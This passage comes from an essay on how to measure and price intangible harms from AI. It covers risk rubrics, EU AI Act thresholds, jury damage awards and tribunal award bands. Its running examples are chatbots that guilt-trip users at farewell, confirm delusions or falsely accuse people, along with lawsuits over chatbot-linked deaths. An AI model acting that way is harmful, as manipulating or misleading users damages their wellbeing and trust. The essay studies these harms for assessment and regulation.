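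They also report a mean severity for each risk, which treats the levels as quantities. Suppose one expert is certain that a risk will cause level 3 harm, while another sees an even chance of level 1 and level 5. Both estimates have a mean of 3, but in the financial column, the first expert expects a loss of at most $100 million and the second expects at least $50 billion. The problem is milder in the published results, where dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers have the same mean, 3.49, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition.

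The risk closest to the companion app is "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on AI. It ranked 20th of 24 by mean severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that such gaps may arise because experts find risks outside their own field more striking, or because they have concerns that the rubric does not fully capture. The second explanation is plausible for emotional dependence, since the rubric has nowhere to record it.

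### Ranking harms without numbers

Vei and colleagues, who distrust numerical scores for AI harms, designed AI Harmonics to rank categories of harm from ordinal data alone. In its main form, an assessor first puts the groups that AI might harm in order, from least to most severe. For each category of harm, the assessor then works out what share of the recorded incidents affected each group. The resulting score, AIH, is the area under a curve:

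AIH = ∫₀¹ ℓ(x) dx

The curve ℓ starts at zero and joins the points (f₁ + … + fₖ, k/M) with straight lines. M is the number of groups, and fₖ is the share of incidents that affected the group ranked k. Adding up the strips under the curve gives a form that is easier to calculate:

AIH = f₁ × 1/(2M) + f₂ × 3/(2M) + … + f_M × (2M − 1)/(2M)

Suppose three groups are ranked from businesses through users to vulnerable people, which gives them multipliers of 1/6, 3/6 and 5/6. If every incident of emotional harm affected users, that category scores 0.5. If 60% of financial incidents affected businesses and 40% affected vulnerable people, the financial category scores (0.6 × 1/6) + (0.4 × 5/6), or 0.43. Emotional harm therefore takes priority.

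The multipliers rise in equal steps, so AIH is an average rank on a different scale: (average rank − ½) / M. Averaging ranks assumes that the step from businesses to users equals the step from users to vulnerable people, although Vei and colleagues chose ordinal data to avoid assuming equal steps. If harming a business has a severity of 1, harming a user 2, and harming a vulnerable person 10, the groups keep their order and the AIH scores don't change. But average severity is now 2 for emotional harm and 4.6 for financial harm, which reverses the priority.

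Vei and colleagues demonstrated the method on 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, ranking the groups harmed rather than the harms themselves. Artists and content creators ranked lowest and the general public highest. Psychological and physical harm both scored 0.73 because of the groups they affected, not because anyone had judged distress to be as bad as injury. Autonomy harms scored 0.53, partly because many of those incidents affected artists.

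Vei and colleagues offer this order only as an illustration, and other users of the method can replace it. Swapping a few neighbouring groups barely changed the ranking of categories, but a completely different order could put autonomy anywhere between 0.19 and 0.80.

Giudici and colleagues extended the approach to several dimensions, using MIT's severity ratings instead of a ranking of groups. The tracker has separate ratings for an incident's direct harm, its indirect harm and any harm the rater infers. The researchers combined these ratings using Lorenz zonoids, a multidimensional version of the curves economists use to measure inequality. The resulting indices measure how strongly a category's incidents cluster at particular severity levels. Environmental harm scored highest and malicious content lowest.

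But incidents can also cluster at the bottom of the scale. On the six-point scale in these data, a category in which every incident was rated 1 would have an AIH of 0.25. Direct environmental harm had the highest AIH of any category, 0.2499, because nearly all its incidents had the same very low rating. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high index does not in itself mean greater absolute severity, but an official who used the index as a list of priorities could put the mildest category first.

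### Risk and "significant harm" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It covers harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, and human dignity comes first in the EU's list of fundamental rights. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds no specific method for calculating this risk in either the European Commission's original impact assessment or its recent guidelines. In the impact assessment, the Commission considered that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

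The Act bans some AI practices outright and imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems. Its bans on manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities both carry a condition of significant harm. A companion app that once made a user feel guilty for saying goodbye would almost certainly not meet that condition, but one that drove a user into depression might, since the Act counts psychological health as part of health. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "significant", so providers and regulators must judge the cases in between.

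The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, an article on Mondaq reports. It also added new bans, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. One of them, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), concerns sexual deepfakes made without the person's consent. The harm is largely to dignity, because a fake nude can degrade someone without costing them money.

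### Grading interference with a right

Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, propose grading interference with a right by severity, because European courts already discuss how serious an interference is. Lawyers often treat a right as either respected or violated, which leaves no degrees of severity to measure. On a graded scale, interference becomes more serious until, at some point, a court will find a violation. For example, staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them there interferes more, filming them in their living room through an open window more still, and filming them in the toilet most of all.

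Malgieri and Santos would have an assessor rate severity as low, medium or high on three kinds of parameter:

- **The breach itself:** how seriously the law treats it, how long it lasts, how many people it could affect and whether it is reversible.
- **Perception:** how serious it seems to the individual, to their group and to society.
- **Consequences:** what it changes in people's lives, including their money and wellbeing.

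They leave out the wrongdoer's intent because they think it should affect the fine but not the severity. This makes their method easier to apply to AI, where intent is hard to establish.

The method could rate the companion app high on duration, since it might guilt-trip a regular user every few days for years. Perception might be medium and consequences low. The assessment would then include the wrong itself, even if no measurable damage followed. Malgieri and Santos want this because they think an assessment limited to economic, physical and mental damage misses much of what rights protect.

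However, relying on people's perception of harm is a problem when they enjoy the influence, as some Claude users seemed to when the chatbot confirmed their suspicions. An assessor who relied on those users' views would rate the harm as low. Malgieri and Santos also insist that assessors should judge the severity of a case as a whole rather than add up separate scores. Their method can help a regulator explain why one case is worse than another, but it doesn't produce a number that could be multiplied by 50 million farewells to estimate the total harm.

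### Units, events and risk hacking

Turning the Act's definition into a calculation requires a measure of severity. Gasiola and colleagues favour an ordinal scale of how deeply a system interferes with rights. They consider money a workable unit for the right to property but alien to freedom of expression or democracy, although courts have sometimes put a monetary value on breaches of rights, as in one award of €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data. They suggest that assessors could infer part of the scale from court decisions. A ruling that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business, for example, gives some evidence of how interferences with the two should be ranked. Even a series of such rulings would not directly show how far apart two harms are in severity.

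Probability raises a different problem because it depends on what the assessor counts as the event. Suppose a chatbot manipulates someone into a harmful decision in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The probability is 0.01% per conversation, but about 3.6% per year for a person who has one conversation a day. A service with a million conversations a day would expect 100 cases daily, so at least one is practically certain. On the risk matrix described earlier, the same chatbot could therefore get the lowest likelihood score or the highest. The expected-risk formula avoids this problem if the assessor multiplies the rate by the number of conversations.

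A company with an interest in a low score can exploit such choices, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". The Act allows room for this because providers of systems in listed high-risk areas can avoid the high-risk label if they themselves judge that the system poses no significant risk. To lower its score, a provider could measure probability per interaction or use the bottom of a confidence interval. It could also treat any harm missing from its data as having a probability of zero, so that collecting less data would lower the score. Gasiola and colleagues recommend guarding against this by requiring estimates under several interpretations. An even simpler way for a provider to keep intangible harms out of its score is to choose a scale that doesn't include them.

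They also argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator first judges how severe a harm would be and then estimates probability only for harms above some cut-off. Ranking every harm by expected risk instead could make a terrible but very unlikely harm look minor. The Act's restrictions on live facial recognition by police in public places support this reading, because they apply whatever the probability of harm in a particular case. Their proposal combines this approach with a balancing exercise that also considers the system's purpose and the cost of regulation. For instance, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

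Severity-first assessment favours grave indignities over slight manipulation, even when the slight manipulation adds up to more. In the earlier companion-app example, guilt trips at ten cents each added more to the expected yearly loss than a data breach that cost each victim $2,000. With a cut-off of $100 per instance, the regulator would investigate the breach and never count the guilt trips. Gasiola and colleagues, however, hold that interference with the core of a fundamental right outweighs any purpose the system serves. A regulator who saw an AI system's humiliation of a person as such interference would put it above the cut-off without needing a price.

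### Thresholds set in deaths and dollars

Rules for the most capable AI models concentrate on far larger harms. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Intangible harms such as humiliation don't count toward either threshold, however many people they affect, unless they lead to death, serious injury or property damage. Small harms spread over a year of conversations would not qualify either, because the damage must come from a single incident.

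Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its most advanced models, includes manipulation. A model meets the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to the point where it can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues can test whether a model changes beliefs and behaviour, but no experiment can show that a model has crossed the whole threshold, because the framework gives no number for "severe".

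Google describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory. The framework has a lower tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats where the harm is significant but not severe, and another for models that might undermine human control, but none for manipulation. The manipulation threshold concerns misuse of a model by people who want to cause harm, so a companion app's guilt trips would probably fall outside it, although Google has other policies for risks that the framework does not cover.

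An intangible harm could still, in principle, be as large as these thresholds. The Delphi rubric counts global democratic collapse and a total surveillance state as catastrophic even with no deaths. Whether smaller harms reach that size depends on how many instances there are and how bad each one is. The table takes yearly counts from the earlier examples and uses SB 53's $1 billion only as a measure of size. The farewell counts assume an app with a million conversations a day, and the false-belief counts assume a chatbot with 100 million.

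| Harm | Cases a year | Total at 10 cents each | Total at $1 each | Value per case that would reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative farewells, low estimate | 5.7 million | $0.6 million | $5.7 million | $175 |
| Manipulative farewells, high estimate | 50 million | $5 million | $50 million | $20 |
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 27.7 million | $2.8 million | $27.7 million | $36 |

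A value of $36 seems plausible for a conversation that confirms a delusion, but less so for one that only leaves room for a mistake. A value of $20 looks high for a guilt trip. If an assessor adds these harms up, they could still approach the scale of a catastrophe, even if no single case is very serious.

The limits in SB 53 leave out guilt trips, so applying them never requires comparing guilt trips with deaths. The Delphi rubric puts the two on the same scale once intangible harms have a price. At ten cents each, 50 million manipulative farewells come to $5 million, which is level 3 in the financial column, the same level as 1 to 99 casualties. Some people will object that no number of guilt trips could be as bad as 50 deaths.

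## How judges and juries set damages for distress and indignity

When a court finds that a defendant wronged someone and caused them distress, a judge or jury has to set a sum, however hard the distress is to measure. An assessor could use past awards as severity weights, for example by looking up what juries have given for humiliation or a false accusation and applying that figure to a chatbot that humiliates or falsely accuses someone. Whether the figure is a suitable weight depends on how the jury reached it.

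### From the wrong to the figure

Suppose a California insurer's chatbot rejects a valid claim and accuses the customer of lying, and the customer sues the insurer over the humiliation.

The customer must first fit the complaint to a wrong that courts already recognise. Here it would be bad faith, an insurer's unreasonable refusal to pay what it owes. In a federal court, the customer would also have to show a concrete injury. The customer must then prove the distress. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), plaintiffs usually do this by showing the circumstances of the wrong and its effect on them. Distress is subjective, but other people can observe it in a person's conduct. For example, the customer might testify about sleepless nights, and a spouse might confirm them.

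The judge then instructs the jury. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2350. Damages for Bad Faith* requires the customer to prove the amount of the damages, though not the exact amount, and tells jurors not to "speculate or guess". According to the Council's *CACI No. 3905A. Physical Pain, Mental Suffering, and Emotional Distress (Noneconomic Damage)* (2025), "No fixed standard exists" for setting these damages, so jurors must use the evidence and their common sense to decide on a reasonable amount. They agree on a figure and write it on the verdict form, usually without explaining it.

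The insurer can appeal against the size of the award, but the traditional test gives juries wide discretion. The legal research service Alexi quotes *Fleming v. Safeco* (1984), another dispute with an insurer, in which a California appeals court would intervene only if a sum "shocks the moral sense" and suggests that passion or prejudice swayed the jury. The court accepted that people may legitimately differ widely about reasonable compensation, so two juries might award $20,000 and $200,000 for the same humiliation and both awards could stand.

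Texas judges have tried to tighten the test. In *Gregory v. Chohan*, four people died in a pile-up after a truck jackknifed. A jury awarded one victim's family about $15 million for mental anguish and lost companionship, but the state's highest court reversed the award (Johnson, 2023, *Texas Supreme Court Reverses $15M Jury Award*). The lead opinion requires a "rational connection, supported by evidence" between the injury and the amount, according to JD Supra. It also condemns "unsubstantiated anchoring", such as when lawyers mention the price of a fighter jet or a famous painting to make a large request seem normal (Locke Lord, 2023).

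But Locke Lord also asks how evidence could ever support an amount of this kind. The judges in *Sarah Gregory and New Prime, Inc. v. Jaswinder Chohan* disagreed. Devine (2023) voted for the same result but wrote separately, starting from the premise that the value of a life is "inherently unquantifiable".

### What each kind of damages measures

American courts award several kinds of damages, and an assessor who mixes them up will get the wrong weight.

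| Kind of damages | What the plaintiff must show | What the sum reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | A wrong, and the injury it caused | The injury, including any distress |
| Presumed | A wrong that almost always causes injury | An injury that nobody has proved |
| Nominal | A violated right | The importance of the right, as a token |
| Punitive | Conduct bad enough to punish, such as malice | Punishment and deterrence |

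*Carey v. Piphus* concerned two Chicago schoolboys. In 1974, one school suspended Jarius Piphus for 20 days after the principal saw him passing round what smelled like marijuana. Another had suspended Silas Brisco, a sixth-grader, for refusing to take off an earring, which he described as a symbol of Black pride and the principal regarded as a gang sign. The trial judge ruled that suspending the boys without a proper hearing violated their constitutional rights. They had asked for $3,000 and $5,000, but the judge awarded nothing because they offered no evidence of harm. An appeals court thought they deserved substantial damages for an injury "inherent in the nature of the wrong".

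The Supreme Court disagreed. If the schools would have suspended the boys even after a fair hearing, the boys could recover no more than one dollar unless they proved that the lack of a hearing had itself hurt them. The justices doubted that every faulty procedure causes distress, since some people don't know about the fault until a lawyer points it out. A boy's distress might also have come from the suspension rather than the missing hearing. Both doubts apply to chatbots, since a user may never notice the manipulation, and a lonely user's low mood may have other causes.

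The token dollar marks the right as important but doesn't measure what the violation was worth. An assessor who multiplied it by the 50 million manipulative farewells in the earlier high estimate would get $50 million, with no evidence of harm to support that figure. The ruling is still a useful precedent for process harm, because the court recognized the wrong as real without guessing at its size.

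Courts have long treated defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation, differently. For the gravest falsehoods, jurors may award a substantial sum without any evidence of loss. In the case of spoken words, these are accusations of a crime, a loathsome disease, unfitness for one's trade or serious sexual misconduct. Defenders of the rule argue that such statements are almost certain to do serious harm and that the harm is extremely difficult to prove. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the rule to the schoolboys, calling it "an oddity of tort law," a phrase from *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). In *Gertz*, the Court had already barred awards without evidence of loss in many cases unless the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth.

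An assessor could apply the reasoning behind presumed damages without using the sums awarded. A sexual deepfake of a real person is very likely to humiliate them, and that harm is hard to document, so it is reasonable to assume some harm in every case. The assumption is weaker when a chatbot guilt-trips users for saying goodbye, because many of them aren't bothered by it.

Punitive damages come on top of compensation. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, set out the standard economic argument for them. Many wrongdoers never have to pay, so to deter them a court should raise the total in proportion:

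Total damages = harm ÷ probability that the wrongdoer has to pay

If a deceptive chatbot does $50 of harm to each victim and only 1 victim in 20 wins a case, damages should total $1,000 per successful case, of which $950 is punitive. An assessor who mistook the $1,000 for the harm to each victim and multiplied it by 20 would estimate $20,000 of harm when the true figure was $1,000. The assessor also can't work backwards from a real award to the harm, because jurors seldom set damages this way. Sunstein and colleagues found that jurors punish according to how outrageous the conduct seems.

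### Dignity without a common scale

Another problem with compensatory awards for indignity is that they come from several torts, each with its own requirements. For battery, contact counts as offensive if it offends "a reasonable sense of personal dignity", a test that Open Casebook's *Intentional Torts* quotes from an Ohio ruling. The diner in *Fisher*, the restaurant case described earlier, could sue for battery because a maître d' snatched his plate. A chatbot touches nobody, so a claim over equally contemptuous words from one would need a different tort, and perhaps none would fit.

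In *The Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts*, Abraham and White attribute the lack of a unified theory of dignitary torts to the common law, the body of rules that judges build up by deciding cases. Judges rework the claim in front of them and seldom begin from a general idea such as dignity, so they protect it "cause-of-action by cause-of-action". Keating doubts this explanation in his review for Jotwell, because judges using the same method turned negligence into a general principle of responsibility for accidents and created product liability in the mid-twentieth century. He suggests that if judges have not done the same for dignity, the reason must lie in the subject itself, perhaps in how elusive the concept is.

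Abraham and White's second explanation is free speech. After *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), judges began to test these torts against the First Amendment, and the torts stopped growing. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), for instance, the Supreme Court threw out a claim for emotional distress over hateful picketing of a serviceman's funeral because the picketers were speaking on a matter of public concern. *A Missing Piece of the Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts* (2019) adds that some of the torts did not die out and that courts now decide those cases under public accommodations laws, which bar businesses open to the public from discriminating.

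An assessor therefore cannot treat a low award, or none, as a sign that the harm was slight. The mourners in *Snyder* lost their case, but their distress was presumably no less severe for that.

### Agreement on outrage, scatter in dollars

Similar successful claims can produce very different awards. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, ran an experiment to find out why. They had 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, read ten short cases in which an injured customer sued a company. The researchers varied the size of the company and, in four of the cases, how badly the customer was hurt. They asked participants to assume that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation.

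One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and another rated how severely the company deserved to be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named a sum in punitive damages.

The researchers averaged the punishment ratings separately for men and women, for Black, white and Hispanic participants, and for people with different incomes and ages. Every pair of groups put the 28 versions in almost the same order, with a median correlation of 0.99 (1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation). Women were slightly harsher than men, by about half a point on outrage and a third of a point on punishment.

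The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each case and taking the median. They repeated this with new juries and checked how closely the second set of results matched the first. They also tried juries of 30.

| What the juries judged | Correlation, juries of 12 | Correlation, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage (0 to 6) | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment (0 to 6) | 0.89 | 0.97 |
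| Punitive damages in dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of variation that two sets have in common, is about 79% for punishment ratings from juries of 12 but only 18% for dollar awards. Participants most wanted to punish a large company that had badly injured a customer called Joan. The simulated awards in her case ran from $500,000 to $15 million, leaving out the most extreme 5%. They ran from $100,000 to $1 million in a milder case, with a customer called Susan. An unlucky draw of jurors could therefore give Susan twice as much as Joan, although Joan's case had a much higher punishment rating (5.1 against 3.3).

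The punitive awards also depended on the defendant's size, which is irrelevant to the victim. Participants awarded an average of $1,009,994 against large companies and $526,398 against medium-sized ones, though they rated the conduct equally outrageous. More serious injury raised the average by less, from $727,599 to $1,171,251, and did not change the outrage ratings. Punitive awards are therefore a poor measure of how badly a manipulative message hurts a user, because they depend so heavily on the size of the company that sends it. Outrage ratings reflect the conduct, not the damage, so they might suit process harm, which is also about what someone did to the person, but they would miss outcome harm.

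The experiment had no lawyers, witnesses or discussion among jurors, and it covered only product injuries. Exxon funded it and, as a large company, could itself face punitive awards. Discussion doesn't seem to make awards more consistent. In a later experiment with over 500 mock juries, summarised by Harvard Law School, deliberation made large awards much larger and small ones smaller. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews about twenty such experiments and lists among their main findings that awards became larger and more variable when jurors decided together.

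### The missing reference point

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the scatter to the scale jurors use. A rating scale from 0 to 6 has a description at each end, but dollars start at zero and have no upper limit. Psychologists also use scales with no upper limit, for example to measure how loud a noise seems, but they normally set a reference value first, called a modulus. They play one sound, call it 5, and ask people to rate other sounds against it. Jurors aren't given a modulus, so each makes up their own.

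People without a shared modulus often still agree on ratios. If one listener calls a sound 200 and another calls it 10, and the first then rates a louder sound at 500, the second will probably rate it near 25. Both hear the second sound as two and a half times as loud as the first, but they use different units.

The same could happen with AI harms. Take two jurors who both consider a chatbot posing as a human nurse 100 times as bad as a guilt trip:

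| | Guilt trip | Posing as a nurse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | $1 | $100 | 100 |
| Juror B | $20 | $2,000 | 100 |

Suppose juror A would award $1 in the guilt-trip case and $100 in the nurse case, while juror B would award $20 and $2,000. If each juror judges both cases, either one's awards give the right ratio, which is 100. But real juries see one case each. If B hears only the guilt-trip case and A only the nurse case, the awards are $20 and $100, and the ratio appears to be 5. If they swap cases, the awards are $1 and $2,000, and the ratio appears to be 2,000. Comparing awards from different juries can therefore produce badly wrong severity weights even when everyone agrees about how bad the harms are.

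Seeing one case at a time also pushes the ratings themselves towards the middle of the scale. Participants judged their first case before they saw the others. With other cases for comparison, people rated serious cases as more serious and mild ones as milder. A survey that asks about a single AI harm would probably push ratings towards the middle in the same way.

Some economists and lawyers think the scatter is less alarming than it looks. Sunstein and colleagues cite work by Eisenberg and co-workers, who could predict the logarithms of real punitive awards fairly well from the facts of each case. A logarithm turns equal ratios into equal steps, so this suggests that awards are roughly predictable to within some multiple. Sunstein and colleagues accept the finding but reply that predicting logarithms isn't enough, because companies pay and victims receive dollars. For risk assessment, whether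 a rough multiple is precise enough depends on the decision. A weight that might be three times too high or too low can still separate a ten-cent harm from a $1,000 one, but it can't show which of two similar harms is larger.

The researchers also tested a remedy in which juries gave only a punishment rating, and a formula based on all the participants' answers converted it into dollars. In 25 of the 28 versions, this came closer to the whole sample's median award than the juries' own dollar figures did, and it typically cut the error by more than half. The researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same answers, which probably makes it look more accurate than it is. Because the formula relies on participants' dollar figures, it estimates what a typical Texan in the study would award, which is a stable number but not necessarily a sound one. Fixed bands of awards for each type of injury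 are meant to reduce the same variation by giving every case the same reference points.

This evidence concerns punitive damages. Sunstein and colleagues expect the same problem with compensation for pain, distress and libel, because jurors there also have to express a judgement on a scale with no upper limit. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

### How jurors arrive at a number

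*To Dollars from Sense* (Hans and Reyna, 2011) breaks a juror's reasoning about compensation into stages. The juror first decides whether the plaintiff deserves money, then whether the amount should be low, medium or high, and only then looks for a number that fits. Hans and Reyna call the early judgements "gist", meaning a rough sense of the case without figures.

On this account, jurors first make an ordinal judgement about the size of an award, then turn it into a sum of money. A juror who thinks a humiliated customer deserves a "medium" sum might write $30,000 or $300,000, depending on what "medium" means to them. If this is right, an assessor can trust the rank that an award implies more than the sum itself.

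Jurors often base awards on numbers they hear in court. In an experiment by Hastie, Schkade and Payne, which Sunstein and colleagues describe, the amount the plaintiff demanded affected what mock jurors awarded. This effect, called anchoring, is stronger when people are unsure of their answer, and participants in the Texas study named choosing a dollar amount as the hardest part of the task. The mock jurors in the Hastie experiment also awarded more when the plaintiff lived in their own community than when the plaintiff lived far away.

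Anchors can make awards more consistent without making them sounder. If every lawyer in a type of case asked for $1 million, jury awards might cluster around that figure, but the cluster would reflect the lawyers' habits more than the injury. An assessor could easily mistake it for agreement about severity.

Some anchors do help people set damages. Hans, Helm and Reyna (2018), in *From Meaning to Money*, asked 154 lay people to award damages for an injured person's pain and suffering. Numbers that meant something to the participants helped them choose amounts that matched their own sense of how bad the suffering was. The Texas judges made a similar distinction when they objected to the fighter jet comparison, since the price of a jet has no connection to grief. For AI harms, a meaningful anchor might be the price of a month's subscription to the companion app or of a session with a counsellor.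 Each would pull the answers towards a different figure, so a careful survey would try several anchors and report how much the results changed.

### What AI lawsuits have produced so far

Assessors borrow figures from insurance disputes and road accidents because there are so far hardly any awards in AI cases. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, an app maker's compilation of court records, Moen (2026) found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. The table separates closed cases from open ones.

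| Case | Complaint | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Florida | A companion chatbot caused a 14-year-old's death | Settled, dismissed October 2026 |
| Two families v. Character Technologies, Texas | A defective product and deceptive trade practices | Dismissed at both sides' request, October 2026 |
| Eight US states v. OpenAI | Various illegal practices | Filed October 2026, pending |
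| Starbuck v. Google, US | False AI statements about an activist | Google's bid to dismiss failed, July 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | AI summaries falsely linked them to scams | Google held liable, June 2026; appeal announced |

*Garcia* came closest to a ruling on intangible harm. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google over her son's death. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed, including product liability, but dismissed the only claim directly about distress, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and did not allow her to amend it. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about defects such as missing age checks, not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. The settlement left that question open, and the answer matters for manipulation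 because manipulation usually consists of words.

The terms of the *Garcia* settlement are not on the public docket, and even a published sum would be hard to interpret. A settlement reflects the plaintiff's chance of winning as well as the harm. Leaving legal costs aside, a $1 million settlement could reflect a 10% chance of a $10 million verdict or a 50% chance of a $2 million one. Settlements also depend on what the defendant can pay, and Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after what Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, describes as significant revenue struggles.

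Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three that month, one over the death of a 15-year-old and others over harm to users' mental health. In an earlier complaint, reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. No court has ruled on these allegations.

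If juries eventually award damages in such cases, the awards will be for the gravest harms, because few people would pay a lawyer to sue over a guilt trip that took twenty minutes of their time. To scale an award for a death or a psychotic episode down to a slight manipulation, an assessor would still need a ratio between the two harms, which the award would not provide.

The defamation cases have progressed further on liability. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that the Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, as the company's own words rather than as legally protected search results. The ruling applies German law and may be overturned on appeal. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports only that the US case can proceed.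 If Starbuck wins and the court allows presumed damages, the jury could award a large sum without evidence of the harm the falsehoods caused him.

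## Award bands, statutory sums and mass compensation schemes

Some legal systems make awards more consistent by setting the figures in advance. A court can publish bands for different degrees of humiliation, a legislature can fix one sum for every violation, and a government can use a formula to compensate all the victims of a failed system. An assessor could use any of these schedules to assign a monetary value to intangible harm. The figures vary less than jury awards, but the people who set them often considered more than the severity of the harm.

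### The Vento bands for injured feelings

Angela Vento joined West Yorkshire Police as a probationary constable in 1995. In 1997, fellow officers repeatedly attacked her conduct, private life and character in a way that, an employment tribunal found, they would not have treated a man. She became clinically depressed and had suicidal impulses, and the force dismissed her that December. Three sets of judges then put a figure on the intangible harm, as the Court of Appeal's *Vento v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2002) sets out:

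| | Employment tribunal | Appeal tribunal | Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to feelings | £50,000 | £25,000 | £18,000 |
| Aggravated damages, for high-handed conduct | £15,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Psychiatric injury | £9,000 | £9,000 | £9,000 |
| Total | £74,000 | £39,000 | £32,000 |

The Court of Appeal cut Vento's total award of £74,000 "solely" to bring it closer to awards in other cases, not because it thought she had suffered less than the first tribunal believed. The original total was more than the personal injury guidelines gave for total deafness with loss of speech.

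The judges set three bands to keep later awards consistent. Walker and Clarke (2026), the presidents of the employment tribunals in Scotland and in England and Wales, give the current figures in *Eighth Addendum to Presidential Guidance*.

| Band | 2002 | Claims from 6 April 2026 | Cases it is meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | £500 to £5,000 | £1,300 to £12,600 | Less serious, such as a one-off act |
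| Middle | £5,000 to £15,000 | £12,600 to £37,700 | Serious, but short of the upper band |
| Upper | £15,000 to £25,000 | £37,700 to £62,900 | The most serious, such as a long campaign of harassment |

Awards can exceed the upper band only in the most exceptional cases. Psychiatric injury has its own award, and tribunals must avoid paying twice for the same suffering.

Duration and repetition are the main factors that move a case into a higher band, but a single act can still be serious. MFMac (2019), a Scottish law firm, describes a case in which a tribunal upheld only one incident of harassment, the claimant's dismissal, and still awarded £16,000, well inside the middle band at the time.

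These tribunals already deal with the kind of wrong an AI hiring tool would do if it rejected an applicant because of her race. In a 1988 case cited in *Vento*, a health authority committed a single act of race discrimination by turning down a Black doctor for a post. The first tribunal awarded her £5,000 for injured feelings, the appeal tribunal cut this to £1,000, and the Court of Appeal raised it to £3,000. Bands are meant to prevent such swings, but the top of today's lower band is almost ten times the bottom. An assessor who picks the right band for the hiring tool may still set the weight several times too high or too low.

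A different problem is that the scale's minimum award, now £1,300, does not mark the smallest injury a person can feel. The judges originally advised against awards below £500 because so small a sum might not look like proper recognition of the injury. They also adopted an earlier ruling that low awards would diminish respect for the policy of the discrimination laws. Applying the current minimum to the 50 million manipulative farewells in the earlier high estimate would produce £65 billion a year.

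### Humiliation and loss of dignity in New Zealand

New Zealand's Human Rights Review Tribunal can award damages for "humiliation, loss of dignity, and injury to feelings" after a breach of privacy. Its leading case involved Karen Hammond, who was leaving her job at the credit union NZCU Baywide. On Facebook, she shared with friends a photo of a cake decorated with obscenities about the company. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Record damages awarded for cake photo breach*, a manager coerced a junior employee into showing the photo, took a screenshot, and had it sent to local employment agencies with warnings against hiring Hammond. The company also pressed her new employer to dismiss her. She resigned and was out of work for 10 months.

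The tribunal awarded her NZ$98,000 for humiliation, loss of dignity and injured feelings. It listed her lost income ($38,350), legal expenses ($15,543) and a lost salary benefit ($16,177) separately, so an assessor can work out that the intangible part was 58% of the total.

*Hammond* also introduced three bands: up to $10,000 for less serious cases, $10,000 to $50,000 for serious ones, and more than $50,000 for the most serious. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Awarding damages for emotional harm* explains what has raised or lowered awards:

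| Case | What affected the award | Sum for emotional harm |
|---|---|---|
| *Holmes* | Limited injury to feelings | $400 |
| *Deeming* | He waited nearly five years to sue and had revealed similar information himself | $2,000 |
| *Cook* | Part of the stress came from a separate employment dispute | $6,000 |
| *Williams* | The agency quickly corrected its mistake and apologised | $7,500 |
| *Green* | A school betrayed the trust of a mother and her disabled son | $25,000 each |
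| *Vivash* | The agency destroyed a file and apologised 12 years later | $40,000 |

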